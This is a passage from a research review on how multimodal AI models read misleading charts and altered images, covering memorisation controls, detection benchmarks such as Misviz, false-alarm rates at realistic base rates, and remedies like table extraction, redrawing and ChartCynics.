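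The share of stale answers can overstate or understate recall. A model that misreads the new chart may repeat its earlier answer by chance. When the right answer stays the same after the data change, a model that recalls it gets credit for reading the new chart. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate memory from other causes, such as random variation or harder charts. In one new version, a line peaked at a month without a printed label, so the model had to work out the month from the neighbouring labels, a step the original question did not need.

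Models handled new data best when the answer depended on printed text, and worst when it depended on shapes or on combining shapes with text. Their errors on the new data therefore seem to come more from difficulty reading the image than from reliance on memorised answers.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

Models show much stronger signs of recall on counterfactual images, whose content contradicts what is true or familiar. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things and asked models to count. They gave dogs a fifth leg, birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions.

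Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered set, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. They scored 2.1% on questions about animals' legs. The overall average is too high because the score for optical illusions includes unaltered ones, and counting only the altered illusions would lower the average to about 13%.

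Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.1% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.1%, so the background had made the models more likely to recall the familiar answer. A simple classifier trained on the output of visual encoders identified the number of legs in 95.3% of cases. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the extra leg, but that information did not determine the models' answers.

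Models can make the same kind of error without drawing on knowledge of the world. Vo and colleagues also drew grids of circles or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern around it. The models could not have recalled these grids from training, but they still scored only 22.4%, and 43.5% of their answers followed the surrounding pattern. Some images were also hard for people, whose accuracy under time limits ranged from about 45% to 96%.

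A later study, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), used a cleaner comparison. It has 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. The numbers are mostly small, so counting is easy. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest model score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% on altered ones, well below the open model Gemma 4 31B (64.6%).

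On altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors were the familiar number. Poor counting alone would have spread the errors more evenly. Models also gave the familiar number more often when the team had removed a part (64% to 67% of answers) than when it had added one (22% to 36%). When an ordinary photograph shows only three of a dog's legs, it would usually be sensible to assume that the fourth is hidden behind the others.

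The rise from 17% in the first study to 49.5% in the second doesn't measure progress, because the studies used different pictures and questions. But both found that models that handle ordinary pictures almost perfectly can still fail when one visible detail contradicts what they learned in training. In *CounterCount*, telling the models that some images had unrealistic numbers of parts raised their average accuracy only to 53.8%, and letting four of the models reason before answering raised those four models' average by 3.8 points.

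### Controls for recall

The easiest control to run is a no-image baseline, in which the model gets the question and answer options but no picture. It should score close to chance. If it scores higher, researchers can remove the questions it answers correctly without the image or report them separately. They need to repeat the check for each model, because newer models can answer more questions without the image.

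The images often come with text that could also reveal the answer. *SDGBiasBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite and street-level images, therefore presents each question in four ways: alone, with background text, with images, and with both. For a chart in a news story, the same design would show whether the model got its answer from the article, the chart or neither.

A no-image baseline, which tests a model on the questions alone, can miss answers that the model recalls only when shown the picture. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the name of the subject in their questions with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", accuracy hardly changed. The models recognised the parrot from the picture. Similarly, a model might recall the answer to a question only when shown a well-known chart.

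Invented data solve this problem more directly. CALVI and CHARTOM use them, and a program like *Chartographer*'s can generate new numbers for every test, so that models can't have memorised them. Some charts should contradict the real figures, to show when a model is recalling them. Others should cover invented places or products, so that there is nothing to recall. Mixing the two kinds would make errors hard to interpret.

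Recent data keep a chart realistic and protect against recall for a while, but a no-image baseline is still necessary. A model released a year later may have learned the figures, and even a model that hasn't seen them can often guess them from the previous year's, since the most populous country or the best-selling phone rarely changes.

Researchers can also remove the titles and labels that identify the subject, but they have to keep the axis numbers and anything else the question depends on, such as map legends, which Srivastava and colleagues removed. Replacing names with neutral codes keeps questions about particular places answerable, as in the county maps of *ChoroplethMap-Bench*. But MAPWise shows that new names can add difficulty. Both charts in a pair should use the same codes, so that any added difficulty affects both scores equally.

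### What a test loses without context

Removing context, for example by using invented places, makes it easier to tell whether a model can read an image, but it also takes away the background knowledge that prompts good readers to look again. Someone who knows that gun deaths in Florida rose after 2005 will be suspicious of a chart where they seem to fall, and may then notice the inverted axis. Someone who knows roughly how many people live in two regions can see that a map of case numbers shows little about risk.

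The same knowledge of a subject can also protect a model from being misled, as GPT-4o's results suggest. A test with invented data removes this protection, so it may make a model look easier to mislead than it would be on charts about well-known subjects. Such a test is more realistic for charts about new or obscure subjects.

Context also helps people interpret what they see. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in their altered pictures except the parts to be counted, which raised average accuracy by 4.3 points. They didn't remove more of the picture because it might then be unclear whether, for example, all the legs belonged to one animal.

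Prior knowledge can help by prompting a reader to check the image, but it is harmful when the reader relies on it instead of looking. If a picture shows a dog with five legs and the question is how many legs it has, the best answer is five, perhaps with a remark that the picture looks altered. A model that answers "four" has given the usual number for dogs instead of the number in the picture.

Researchers could measure both effects by applying the same misleader to charts of familiar and invented data. In the earlier example, the model's accuracy fell by 30 points on familiar data and 60 on invented data, so its knowledge prevented errors on 30% of the questions. This difference doesn't show whether the model used its knowledge to check the chart or ignored the chart. To help tell which it did, researchers could also ask about a detail that only the chart contains, such as the value at which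 its axis starts, because a model that ignored the chart could only guess the answer.

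## Spotting deception when asked and resisting it when not

Asking a multimodal model "Is this chart misleading?" about the home-sales chart with the truncated axis tests detection. Asking "How much did sales rise?" tests resistance, because the question is cue-free, meaning it gives no hint that the image may be misleading. A model can do well on either question and badly on the other.

Asking a model about deception directs it to look for flaws, so it may check where the axis starts when asked about flaws but not when asked about sales. Judging whether a chart is misleading can also require less reading than answering a question about its data. A model can call a dual-axis chart misleading just by noticing the second scale, but it has to match each line to its own scale to compare the two series. A model that calls every chart misleading will catch all the misleading ones without reading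 any of them. Conversely, a model that reads the sales figures printed on the bars can calculate the rise correctly without noticing that the axis is truncated.

### The first detection tests

Lo and Qu (2024), in *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, tested GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini Pro and a small open model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They wrote nine prompts and raised the number of chart issues the models had to look for from 5 to 10 and then to 21. Some of the issues, such as a missing title, make a chart unclear but not deceptive.

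In the first prompt, the four models had to judge whether a chart showed its data "truthfully or misleadingly". All four identified all 15 misleading charts in the test, but they also labelled most of the 12 sound ones misleading. GPT-4 judged three of the sound charts correctly, Copilot and LLaVA-NeXT one each, and Gemini none. The models also often gave the wrong reasons for calling the misleading charts misleading. GPT-4 mentioned the main problem with 7 of the 15, and LLaVA-NeXT with 2.

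Another prompt first asked factual questions, such as whether the axis started at zero, and then gave a checklist. With this prompt, GPT-4 mentioned the right issue in 14 of 15 cases but still cleared only three sound charts. The most effective prompt for all 21 issues spread the questions over four rounds of conversation. With it, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only one of the 12 sound charts but missed a third of the 63 misleading ones. Because the test included so few sound charts, GPT-4's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 40%.

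A useless detector can get a high score, as one of Copilot's results shows. When a prompt asked only for a list of issues, Copilot flagged 74 of 75 charts, and the one it cleared was misleading. It still had an F1 score of 0.91. F1 here combines the share of misleading charts it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. A program that flagged all 75 charts would also have scored 0.91, because 63 of them were misleading.

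Lo and Qu also saw models contradict themselves within a conversation, for example by mentioning that a title was missing but then not listing it as an issue. If a model can omit a flaw it has already identified when asked to find flaws, it may also fail to account for one when asked about the sales a chart shows.

*Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?* (Alexander, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of GPT-4 on charts from tweets about COVID-19. The dataset had 1,618 examples of misleaders and as many tweets without any. Each prompt named one misleader, and the model gave a certainty score from 0 to 100 that the chart contained it. Some prompts added a definition of the misleader, three examples of it, or both.

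The results are AUC scores. An AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen misleading chart than to a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the scores for GPT-4o:

| Misleader | Name only | With definition | With examples | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual axis | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
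| Value shown as area or volume | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Cherry-picking | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Inverted axis | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Truncated axis | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| All 14 misleaders | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Including definitions in the prompt helped overall, but adding examples made GPT-4o worse at finding design faults. Alexander and colleagues suggest that long prompts can distract a model. In one case, GPT-4V confused an example with the chart it was supposed to judge and reached the right verdict by chance.

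GPT-4o was almost perfect at spotting dual axes. In the question-answering tests described earlier, however, 19 models including GPT-4o averaged only 35.5% on dual-axis charts. The charts and prompts differed, but the gap is what one would expect if noticing a second scale is easier than reading both scales correctly. GPT-4o was much worse at detecting inverted axes, even when the prompt named and defined them, though that result is based on only 29 examples.

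### Misviz and three kinds of detector

Lo and Qu's test was small, and the tweets that Alexander and colleagues used are hard for others to obtain because X charges for access and posts disappear. Misviz, which Tonglet and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, is larger and openly available. It contains 2,604 real charts, 1,791 of them misleading. The misleading charts come from the website WTF Visualizations, the Reddit forum r/dataisugly and an earlier research collection. The honest ones come from another Reddit forum, r/dataisbeautiful.

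Tonglet and colleagues chose 12 misleaders for the benchmark that are common in practice, break a design rule, distort the data rather than just confuse the reader, and can be recognised without specialist knowledge. They include the faults in scales and encoding described earlier, as well as pie charts whose slices don't form a whole and age groups of unequal width. The benchmark excludes cherry-picking and slanted captions. Labelling was difficult even for crowdworkers with doctorates, whose agreement on which misleaders a chart contained was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

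The synthetic charts mentioned earlier form a second collection, Misviz-synth. Tonglet and colleagues put its size at 81,814 charts in the conference abstract, but at 57,665 on their project page and in the full text.

The team compared three kinds of detector. The first is a set of nine multimodal models that received definitions of the misleaders but no special training. The second is a linter, a program that applies fixed rules, such as flagging any vertical axis that starts above zero. It covers six misleaders and needs the axis labels and their positions, which a separate model, DePlot, extracts from the image. The third is a classifier trained on synthetic charts. One version uses only the image, and the other also uses the extracted axis data.

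The table shows how some of them performed. The false alarm rates follow from the published scores and the real test set's mix of 1,441 misleading charts and 636 honest ones. The last two columns give the share of misleading charts for which the detector named exactly the right misleaders.

| Detector | Real misleading charts caught | Real honest charts flagged | Exact misleaders, real | Exact misleaders, synthetic |
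|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 90.1% | 32% | 58.8% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.3% | 39% | 53.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.5% | 60% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Linter with DePlot | 20.4% | 27% | 6.6% | 47.6% |
| Classifier, image only | 88.3% | 71% | 11.1% | 68.0% |
| Classifier, image and axis | 92.0% | 71% | 12.3% | 69.5% |

The two OpenAI models were clearly the best on real charts. GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict on 84.1% of them, whereas flagging every chart as misleading would have scored 69%. But it also flagged about two in five honest charts. Part of its success may come from using polished design as a clue that a chart is honest, since the honest charts all came from a forum for high-quality work.

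Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on real charts. In 14, the model misapplied a definition, for example by reporting a dual axis because a chart had several lines. In 10, it misjudged the size of bars or slices. On synthetic charts, the most common problem was misreading the axis, especially missing uneven intervals on long axes with many labels. Locating a misleader was even harder. When the team asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to draw a box around each one, the overlap between its boxes and those drawn by people averaged 13% of the area the two covered together.

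### From synthetic charts to real ones

After training on synthetic charts, the classifiers could recognise misleaders in charts from the same program, but they did much worse on real charts. The classifier that used axis information named the exact misleader on 69.5% of misleading synthetic charts and 12.3% of real ones.

The classifier's simple verdicts seem to transfer much better, with 72.5% correct on synthetic charts and 72.8% on real ones. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the classifiers can generalise for this simpler task, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because flagging every real chart as misleading would score only about three points lower. The classifier did learn something, flagging 92% of the misleading charts and 71% of the honest ones, but a detector that flags most honest charts has limited use. The team also used some real charts during training to choose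 which version of the classifier to keep, so the transfer was not entirely from synthetic data.

The linter, by contrast, failed because DePlot gave it wrong information about the axes of real charts. DePlot had learned to read axes drawn by one plotting program and could not read the variety of real designs. As a result, the linter flagged non-misleading real charts more often than misleading ones. Its rules were sound, since 98.7% of its alarms on synthetic charts were correct, although it caught only half of the misleading ones because it has no rules for the other six misleaders. A linter may still suit a chart designer whose software can supply the axis details directly.

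### Why most alarms can be false

About 70% of the charts in Misviz are misleading, a share that people are unlikely to encounter in ordinary reading. When misleading charts are rare, most of a model's warnings can be false, as with forged satellite images.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 charts are misleading, and a detector flags 90% of the misleading charts and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 45 of the 50 misleading charts and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so 32% of the charts it flags are misleading. On a test with 500 charts of each kind, 90% of the charts the same detector flags would be misleading.

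In general, if a share $\pi$ of charts is misleading, and the detector flags a share $r$ of misleading charts and a share $f$ of honest ones, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The next table applies this formula to the imaginary detector and to two from Misviz, assuming their rates stay the same across settings.

| Share of charts that are misleading | Imaginary detector | OpenAI o3 | Classifier, image and axis |
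|---|---|---|---|
| 69%, as in the Misviz test | 95% | 87% | 75% |
| 24% | 74% | 47% | 29% |
| 5% | 32% | 13% | 6% |

If 5% of charts were misleading, a chart flagged by the classifier would be barely more likely to be misleading than one chosen at random. A detector that catches 90% of misleading charts would have to flag fewer than 5% of honest ones for half of its flags to be correct.

The middle row reflects real data. Alexander and colleagues drew their examples from a collection of 9,958 tweets with charts about COVID-19, of which 2,373 had at least one misleader. The share may be lower in ordinary news or company reports, since COVID-19 was a heated subject.

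A detection test therefore needs a realistic proportion of honest charts, or at least enough of them to measure the false alarm rate accurately, so that users can work out how the detector would perform in their own setting. The honest charts also have to resemble the ones the detector will be used on. Charts chosen for their high quality may be easier to recognize as honest than the average chart in a news story.

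### Newer models still flag too much

Tests of newer models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, show the same tendency. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, gave 16 models 2,336 of the COVID-19 tweets, half of them misleading. The prompt did not name particular faults to look for. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.23 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels.

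GPT-5.4 had the highest score. It flagged 86.3% of the misleading tweets, but only 56.4% of the tweets it flagged were misleading, so it also flagged about two-thirds of the honest ones. In the original collection, where 24% of the tweets are misleading, only about 29% of the tweets it flagged would be misleading. Gemma 3 flagged almost every tweet. The models' explanations for honest and misleading tweets were also so similar that a computer analysis of their meaning could hardly separate them.

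Blasilli and Angelini then tested the models on 130 charts from a gallery of misleading visualizations. Gemma 3 caught 99.2% of them, the highest share of any model, because it tends to flag every chart and the gallery has no honest ones for it to flag wrongly.

The researchers describe their main test as one without warning, but they told the models in the prompt that a chart "may or may not be misleading" and asked for a verdict. That is still a cue, though a weaker one than naming a misleader, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would mention a problem to someone who asked only about the data.

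*When Visuals Aren't the Problem* (Lalai, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,015 pairs of a chart and a caption. Of these pairs, 1,110 have a fault only in the chart, 793 only in the caption and 501 in both, while 611 have none. All eight models were better at identifying design faults than faulty reasoning in captions, such as claiming that one thing caused another because it happened first. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had an F1 score of 0.63 on design faults and 0.52 on reasoning faults.

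Gemini 3 Pro identified at least some of the right labels in 89% of pairs but the exact set in only 23%. For GPT-5, the figures were 86% and 12%. Clean pairs make up 20% of the total, so a program that always answered "none" would have more exact matches than GPT-5. Even if all of GPT-5's exact matches were clean pairs, it would still have reported a fault in about 40% of the clean ones. Lalai and colleagues conclude that models often detect a problem without correctly identifying it.

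### A detector for every chart

The main objection to these tests is that they overstate how well a model would protect an ordinary user. People who suspect a chart may ask whether it is misleading, but those most at risk don't suspect it and ask only what it shows. Cues help detection, since adding a definition raised GPT-4o's average AUC from 0.72 to 0.82. Mahbub and colleagues found that even advanced models are often misled when given no cue.

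Developers could reasonably reply that the user doesn't have to provide the cue, because a deployed system could inspect every chart before answering questions about it. In *MisVisFix* (2026), Das and Mueller describe an existing tool of this kind, an interactive dashboard that uses language models to detect, explain and correct misleading charts. For such a system, a test with cues measures a task it would perform in actual use.

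The reply makes detection scores relevant, but they still don't measure resistance. A system that inspects every chart will mostly inspect honest ones, so false alarms become its main problem. If it warns users about a third of honest charts, they may learn to ignore it. Inspection also takes more computation. Alexander and colleagues used a separate query for each misleader, which would mean 14 queries per chart, and they say this would not scale.

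Correctly identifying a chart as misleading also does not answer the original question about it. A system that detects an inverted axis still has to read the values in the right order. It could add a warning to the prompt or try to repair the chart, but only testing the resulting answers can show whether that helps.

The detector may also miss the same charts that mislead the model. Suppose a model answers wrongly on 40% of misleading charts, a detector catches 90% of them, and the model answers correctly whenever a chart is flagged. If the detector's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the error rate falls to 4%. If the detector misses only charts that the model misreads, the error rate falls only to 10%. This overlap is plausible when the same model does both jobs, since misreading an axis can lead it both to miss the deception and to answer wrongly.

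Inverted axes are the clearest reason for concern. They harmed answers in VisDeception by far the most, including GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was also poor at detecting them in tweets. Yet they appear in only 1.2% of Misviz charts, so a detector could miss every one and its overall score would barely drop. Misrepresentation is the most common misleader in Misviz, at 32.6%, but a model can often overcome it by reading the printed values. Researchers should therefore report a detection score for each misleader and compare it with how much that misleader harms answers.

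A direct test of the developers' reply would run the whole system, including the detector, on paired charts with questions that don't hint at deception. It would also include many charts that aren't misleading, to measure how often false alarms turn correct answers into wrong ones.

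## Methods that make models harder to mislead, and their cost on clean charts

Most remedies for misleading charts try to make a model answer from a chart's numbers instead of its shapes. The model first writes down the data or describes the axes, then answers the question. Each extra step can introduce a mistake, so a remedy may cause wrong answers about honest charts that the model would otherwise have read correctly. Remedies therefore need testing on both misleading and honest charts.

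### Six methods on the same charts

Tonglet and colleagues compared six methods, none of which requires retraining, on the 143 misleading and 124 clean questions from their accuracy study. They used three open models that had scored worse than guessing on misleading charts.

The simplest method adds a warning to the prompt. For a chart with uneven ticks, the warning is that the tick values on one axis are not equally spaced. Three other methods keep the image and add text that the model has extracted from it. This text is the axis labels and tick values, the full data table, or both.

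The remaining two methods remove the original chart. In table-based answering, the multimodal model extracts the data table, and a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers from the table alone. In redrawing, Qwen2.5-7B writes code that plots the table with Matplotlib's default settings, and the multimodal model answers from the new chart. If the code fails to run, the multimodal model gets the original chart.

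Each cell below gives accuracy in percent on misleading charts, then on clean ones.

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 22.4 / 48.4 | 24.5 / 56.5 | 23.8 / 57.3 |
| Warning | 23.1 / 50.8 | 29.4 / 55.7 | 24.5 / 57.3 |
| Image and axes | 21.7 / 48.4 | 28.0 / 51.6 | 23.8 / 56.5 |
| Image and table | 28.0 / 50.0 | 21.0 / 46.8 | 25.9 / 50.8 |
| Image, table and axes | 28.0 / 47.6 | 23.8 / 49.2 | 25.2 / 54.8 |
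| Table alone | 42.0 / 41.1 | 39.9 / 47.6 | 44.1 / 52.4 |
| Redrawn chart | 32.2 / 46.0 | 39.2 / 53.2 | 25.9 / 52.4 |

Tonglet and colleagues report that answering from the table alone raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points. It also lowered accuracy on clean charts significantly for two of the models, by up to 8.5 points. (The paper's tables give slightly different starting scores, so the differences above don't match these figures exactly.)

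Redrawing significantly helped Qwen2-VL and Ovis but not InternVL. Accuracy on clean charts fell for all three models, by 2.4 to 4.9 points. The team counts it in the method's favour that none of these losses was statistically significant, but a test with 124 questions can easily miss a real loss of that size.

The other four methods did not significantly improve performance on misleading charts. Warnings added at most 4.9 points, even though the researchers told the model exactly which fault each chart had. A real system would first have to find the fault, so it would probably gain less.

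Extracted axes failed for a different reason. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, each model extracted the axes correctly for 20 to 25 charts but still gave a wrong answer on at least 15 of those. A list of tick values doesn't contain the data, so the model still has to match each point in the image to the axis. The axes also don't help with faults such as 3D effects.

### Why the table works better without the image

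The table helped much less when the models also received the image. With the table and image together, accuracy on misleading charts rose by 5.6 points for Qwen2-VL and 2.1 for InternVL, and fell by 3.5 for Ovis. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the image than on the table. For example, if a line on an inverted axis seems to fall while the table shows rising values, a model that relies on the image will still answer "fell".

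This explanation is plausible, but the comparison without the image also uses a different model to answer, Qwen2.5-7B, which may be better at working with tables. Having each multimodal model answer from its own table, without the image, would separate the two effects.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the model that answers the question. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 39.9% and 46.2% on misleading charts when it answered from tables produced by seven different extractors, which ranged from small specialised programs such as DePlot to GPT-5 mini. ChartGemma, a small chart-reading model, extracts tables well but reasons poorly. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from ChartGemma's tables, accuracy rose from ChartGemma's own 18.9% to 46.2% on misleading charts, and from 23.4% to 46.8% on clean ones.

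The same procedure lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 53.2% to 44.1% on misleading charts and from 81.5% to 61.4% on clean ones. GPT-5 mini reasons much better than Qwen2.5-7B, so passing the question to the weaker model lost more accuracy than removing the image gained. With redrawing, GPT-5 mini still answers the question itself, and its accuracy rose by only 2.8 points on misleading charts and fell by only 3.2 points on clean ones.

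Part of the loss on clean charts probably also comes from the answering step. Tonglet and colleagues attribute the loss to tables with wrong or missing values, but when Qwen2.5-7B reasoned step by step before answering, the loss nearly disappeared with Qwen2-VL's tables and became a gain with InternVL's. Better reasoning can't restore a missing value, which suggests that the model had been using some good tables poorly. However, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on clean charts when combined with redrawing.

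### When the design corrupts the table

A misleading design can cause errors in the table a model extracts from a chart, as well as in its answer. InternVL extracted correct tables from six of seven charts whose bars or slices didn't match their printed values, because it could copy the printed numbers. It did so for only one of twelve charts with 3D effects and none of eight with dual axes. On one dual-axis chart, it read both lines against the left axis for four years and then switched to the right axis for the fifth.

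This is common in the CHARTOM pairs. A perfect extractor would produce the same table from the faithful and the misleading chart in each pair, but for all three models, the two tables matched exactly in only 4 of 56 pairs.

Redrawing carries these errors into the new chart. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, 11 to 13 of the redrawn versions had the right design and the right values, depending on the model. Another 7 to 12 had the right design but wrong values. A redrawn chart with wrong values can be worse than the original in one respect, because it no longer has the odd axis that might have made a careful reader suspicious. Four of the 30 were maps, which this method can't redraw.

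Some apparent successes are also accidental. In three to six of 30 sampled cases, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer from an incorrect table. Typically, the right answer was "not enough information", and the model chose it because the extractor had lost some values.

### Describing the chart before answering

Mahbub and colleagues tried a two-stage method that keeps the image and adds a fuller description of the chart. The model first converts the chart into structured text that lists the data, the type of mark, the range and direction of each axis, and whether the chart is 2D or 3D. It then receives the question, the image and this description.

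The prompts don't mention deception, so the team presents the method as suitable for users who suspect nothing. But the description includes an optional field for "visual warnings", which is a mild hint to look for problems. Models often used this field to note inverted or truncated axes.

The table shows each model's Deception Score with and without the description. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Direct answer | Description first |
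|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.561 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 0.513 |

Eight of the ten models improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest proportional drop (76%), while Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-4o had the largest absolute drops. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen model got slightly worse, though changes of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

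Nearly all of Qwen3-VL-32B's improvement came from two kinds of misleader. Its score fell from 2.11 to 0.95 on inverted axes and from 1.80 to 1.01 on charts of an unsuitable type. Its score on truncated axes got worse, rising from 0.15 to 0.30. The method reduced the weakness on inverted axes but did not remove it, as GPT-4o still scored 1.35 on them.

To see why the method fails, Mahbub and colleagues compared the two Gemini models on 50 misleading charts. Sometimes the description was right but the model didn't use it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash described an axis as inverted but still answered from the apparent direction of the line. In other cases the description was wrong. Flash identified a truncated axis but recorded the wrong value for Russia, and the error carried over into its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro got both charts right.

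These results don't show how the method affects accuracy on clean charts. The Deception Score is the average error on misleading charts minus the average error on clean ones, so it also falls when answers about clean charts get worse. Suppose a model's average error is 1.0 steps on misleading charts and 0.5 on clean ones, for a score of 0.5. If the method raised the error on clean charts to 0.8 and didn't change the error on misleading ones, the score would fall to 0.2, although the model would be no better at reading misleading charts.

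### Marking the suspicious region

Region-aware reasoning, which Chen and colleagues developed for *Misleading ChartQA*, directs the model's attention to parts of a chart that may be misleading. The model first receives the chart and a checklist of parts that are often faulty, but not the question. It returns the coordinates of any suspicious regions and explains what may be wrong with them. A script draws boxes around these regions on a copy of the chart. The model then receives the original chart, the marked copy, the explanations and the question, with a reminder that the marks may be mistaken.

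OpenAI's o1 improved the most, from 34.4% to 42.7%. Asking it only to reason step by step gave 38.1%, so nearly half of the gain didn't depend on the boxes. The best open model, InternVL2.5-78B, rose only from 48.0% to 48.8%, and the smallest DeepSeek model fell from 30.9% to 22.4%.

Models that became more accurate didn't always become harder to mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 38.3%, but it also chose the trap answer more often (35.9% of cases, up from 29.5%). Its accuracy rose only because the method reduced its other errors.

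The researchers inspected failures and found that models had marked the wrong region in more than half of them. Even when a model marked the right region and explained the fault, it answered wrongly about a third of the time. Mahbub and colleagues' method fails in much the same two ways.

Every chart in this test was misleading, so we don't know whether the checklist hurts performance on clean charts. There is reason to expect that it does, because it directs the model to look for faults, and the detection tests described earlier show that models report many faults in honest charts.

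### Checking the picture against the numbers

Zhang and colleagues designed a system, ChartCynics, that examines a chart's appearance and its numbers separately and then compares them. One part of the system makes enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes. A model inspects these crops without seeing the question, so the question can't influence what it finds. The model then writes a diagnosis, such as "the y-axis starts at 15,000", and an instruction, such as to ignore bar heights and read the tick values.

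The other path uses text-recognition software to convert everything printed on the chart into a structured document. The system gives more weight to numbers printed directly on bars or points than to values it infers from the axis.

A final model combines the two. It restates the instruction, matches the numbers to the question, names the type of misleader, checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and explains why the trap answer is wrong. If the evidence is insufficient, the model may answer that the chart doesn't allow a conclusion.

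Zhang and colleagues also retested table-based answering and redrawing. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 305 questions from *Misleading ChartQA*.

| Method | Correct | Trap answers | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.6% | 40.0% | 14.4% |
| Table-based answering | 49.2% | 29.5% | 21.3% |
| Redrawn chart | 44.3% | 35.4% | 20.3% |
| ChartCynics, untrained | 60.7% | 24.3% | 15.1% |
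| ChartCynics, trained | 74.4% | 11.1% | 14.4% |

Table-based answering removed about a quarter of the trap answers, but new errors of other kinds cancelled most of the benefit. This helps explain why the method gained less than 4 points here but more than 15 in the earlier comparison. Qwen3-VL-8B reads charts better than the older models did, so faulty tables could turn more of its correct answers into wrong ones.

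The untrained system also helped stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 70.5% to 81.3%, and its trap answers fell from 19.3% to 9.5%. Even without the system, it scored higher than earlier leading models, which had stayed below 50% on this benchmark.

It is unclear how much the system itself adds. In a separate breakdown, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.1% without help, rather than 45.6%. With that higher baseline, the untrained version's gain would be about 8.5 points instead of 15. Adding only the enlarged crops brought the model to 57.4%. The text-recognition software also relies on GPT-4o, so the system does not run on a small open model alone.

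On 122 clean charts, untrained ChartCynics scored 94.3%, compared with 88.5% for ChartMoE, a model specialised in charts. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the system's scepticism does not reduce its accuracy on honest charts. The result does show that the system can read such charts well, but measuring any loss of accuracy would require the score of the same underlying model without the system, and ChartMoE is a different model.

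### Training on misleading charts

Training ChartCynics added almost 14 points to its accuracy. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had access to the true data and wrote 5,238 worked solutions to the benchmark's training questions. Training Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate these solutions raised accuracy to 68.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.4%. In this stage, the model made eight attempts at each question, earning one point for a correct answer and losing two for a trap answer, with smaller rewards for sound reasoning.

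The training and test questions may closely resemble each other, because both come from a collection that GPT-4o expanded from a limited set of expert examples. But training also raised accuracy from 47.5% to 64.6% on 110 misleading charts from other studies, so at least some of what the model learned applies beyond that collection. Only the untrained version was tested on clean charts. The trained version needs that test too, because a model that loses two points for every trap answer might learn to reject the obvious reading even when it is right.

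Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AttackViz, their collection of charts that had already fooled other models, and it lost a lot of accuracy on clean charts. The training charts came from PlotQA, and the tests also included charts from ChartQA and ChartX.

| Source of test charts | Clean charts | Truncated axis | Inverted axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlotQA | 76.6% → 65.8% | 25.8% → 68.9% | 34.2% → 53.9% |
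| ChartQA | 91.8% → 80.1% | 19.4% → 19.1% | 55.9% → 41.0% |
| ChartX | 94.5% → 70.6% | 66.7% → 44.4% | 24.8% → 21.8% |

Accuracy improved by 12 to 49 points for all eleven misleaders on PlotQA charts, but fell for nine of the ten misleaders tested on ChartX charts. The model seems to have learned techniques that suit PlotQA's charts rather than a general way to read an axis.

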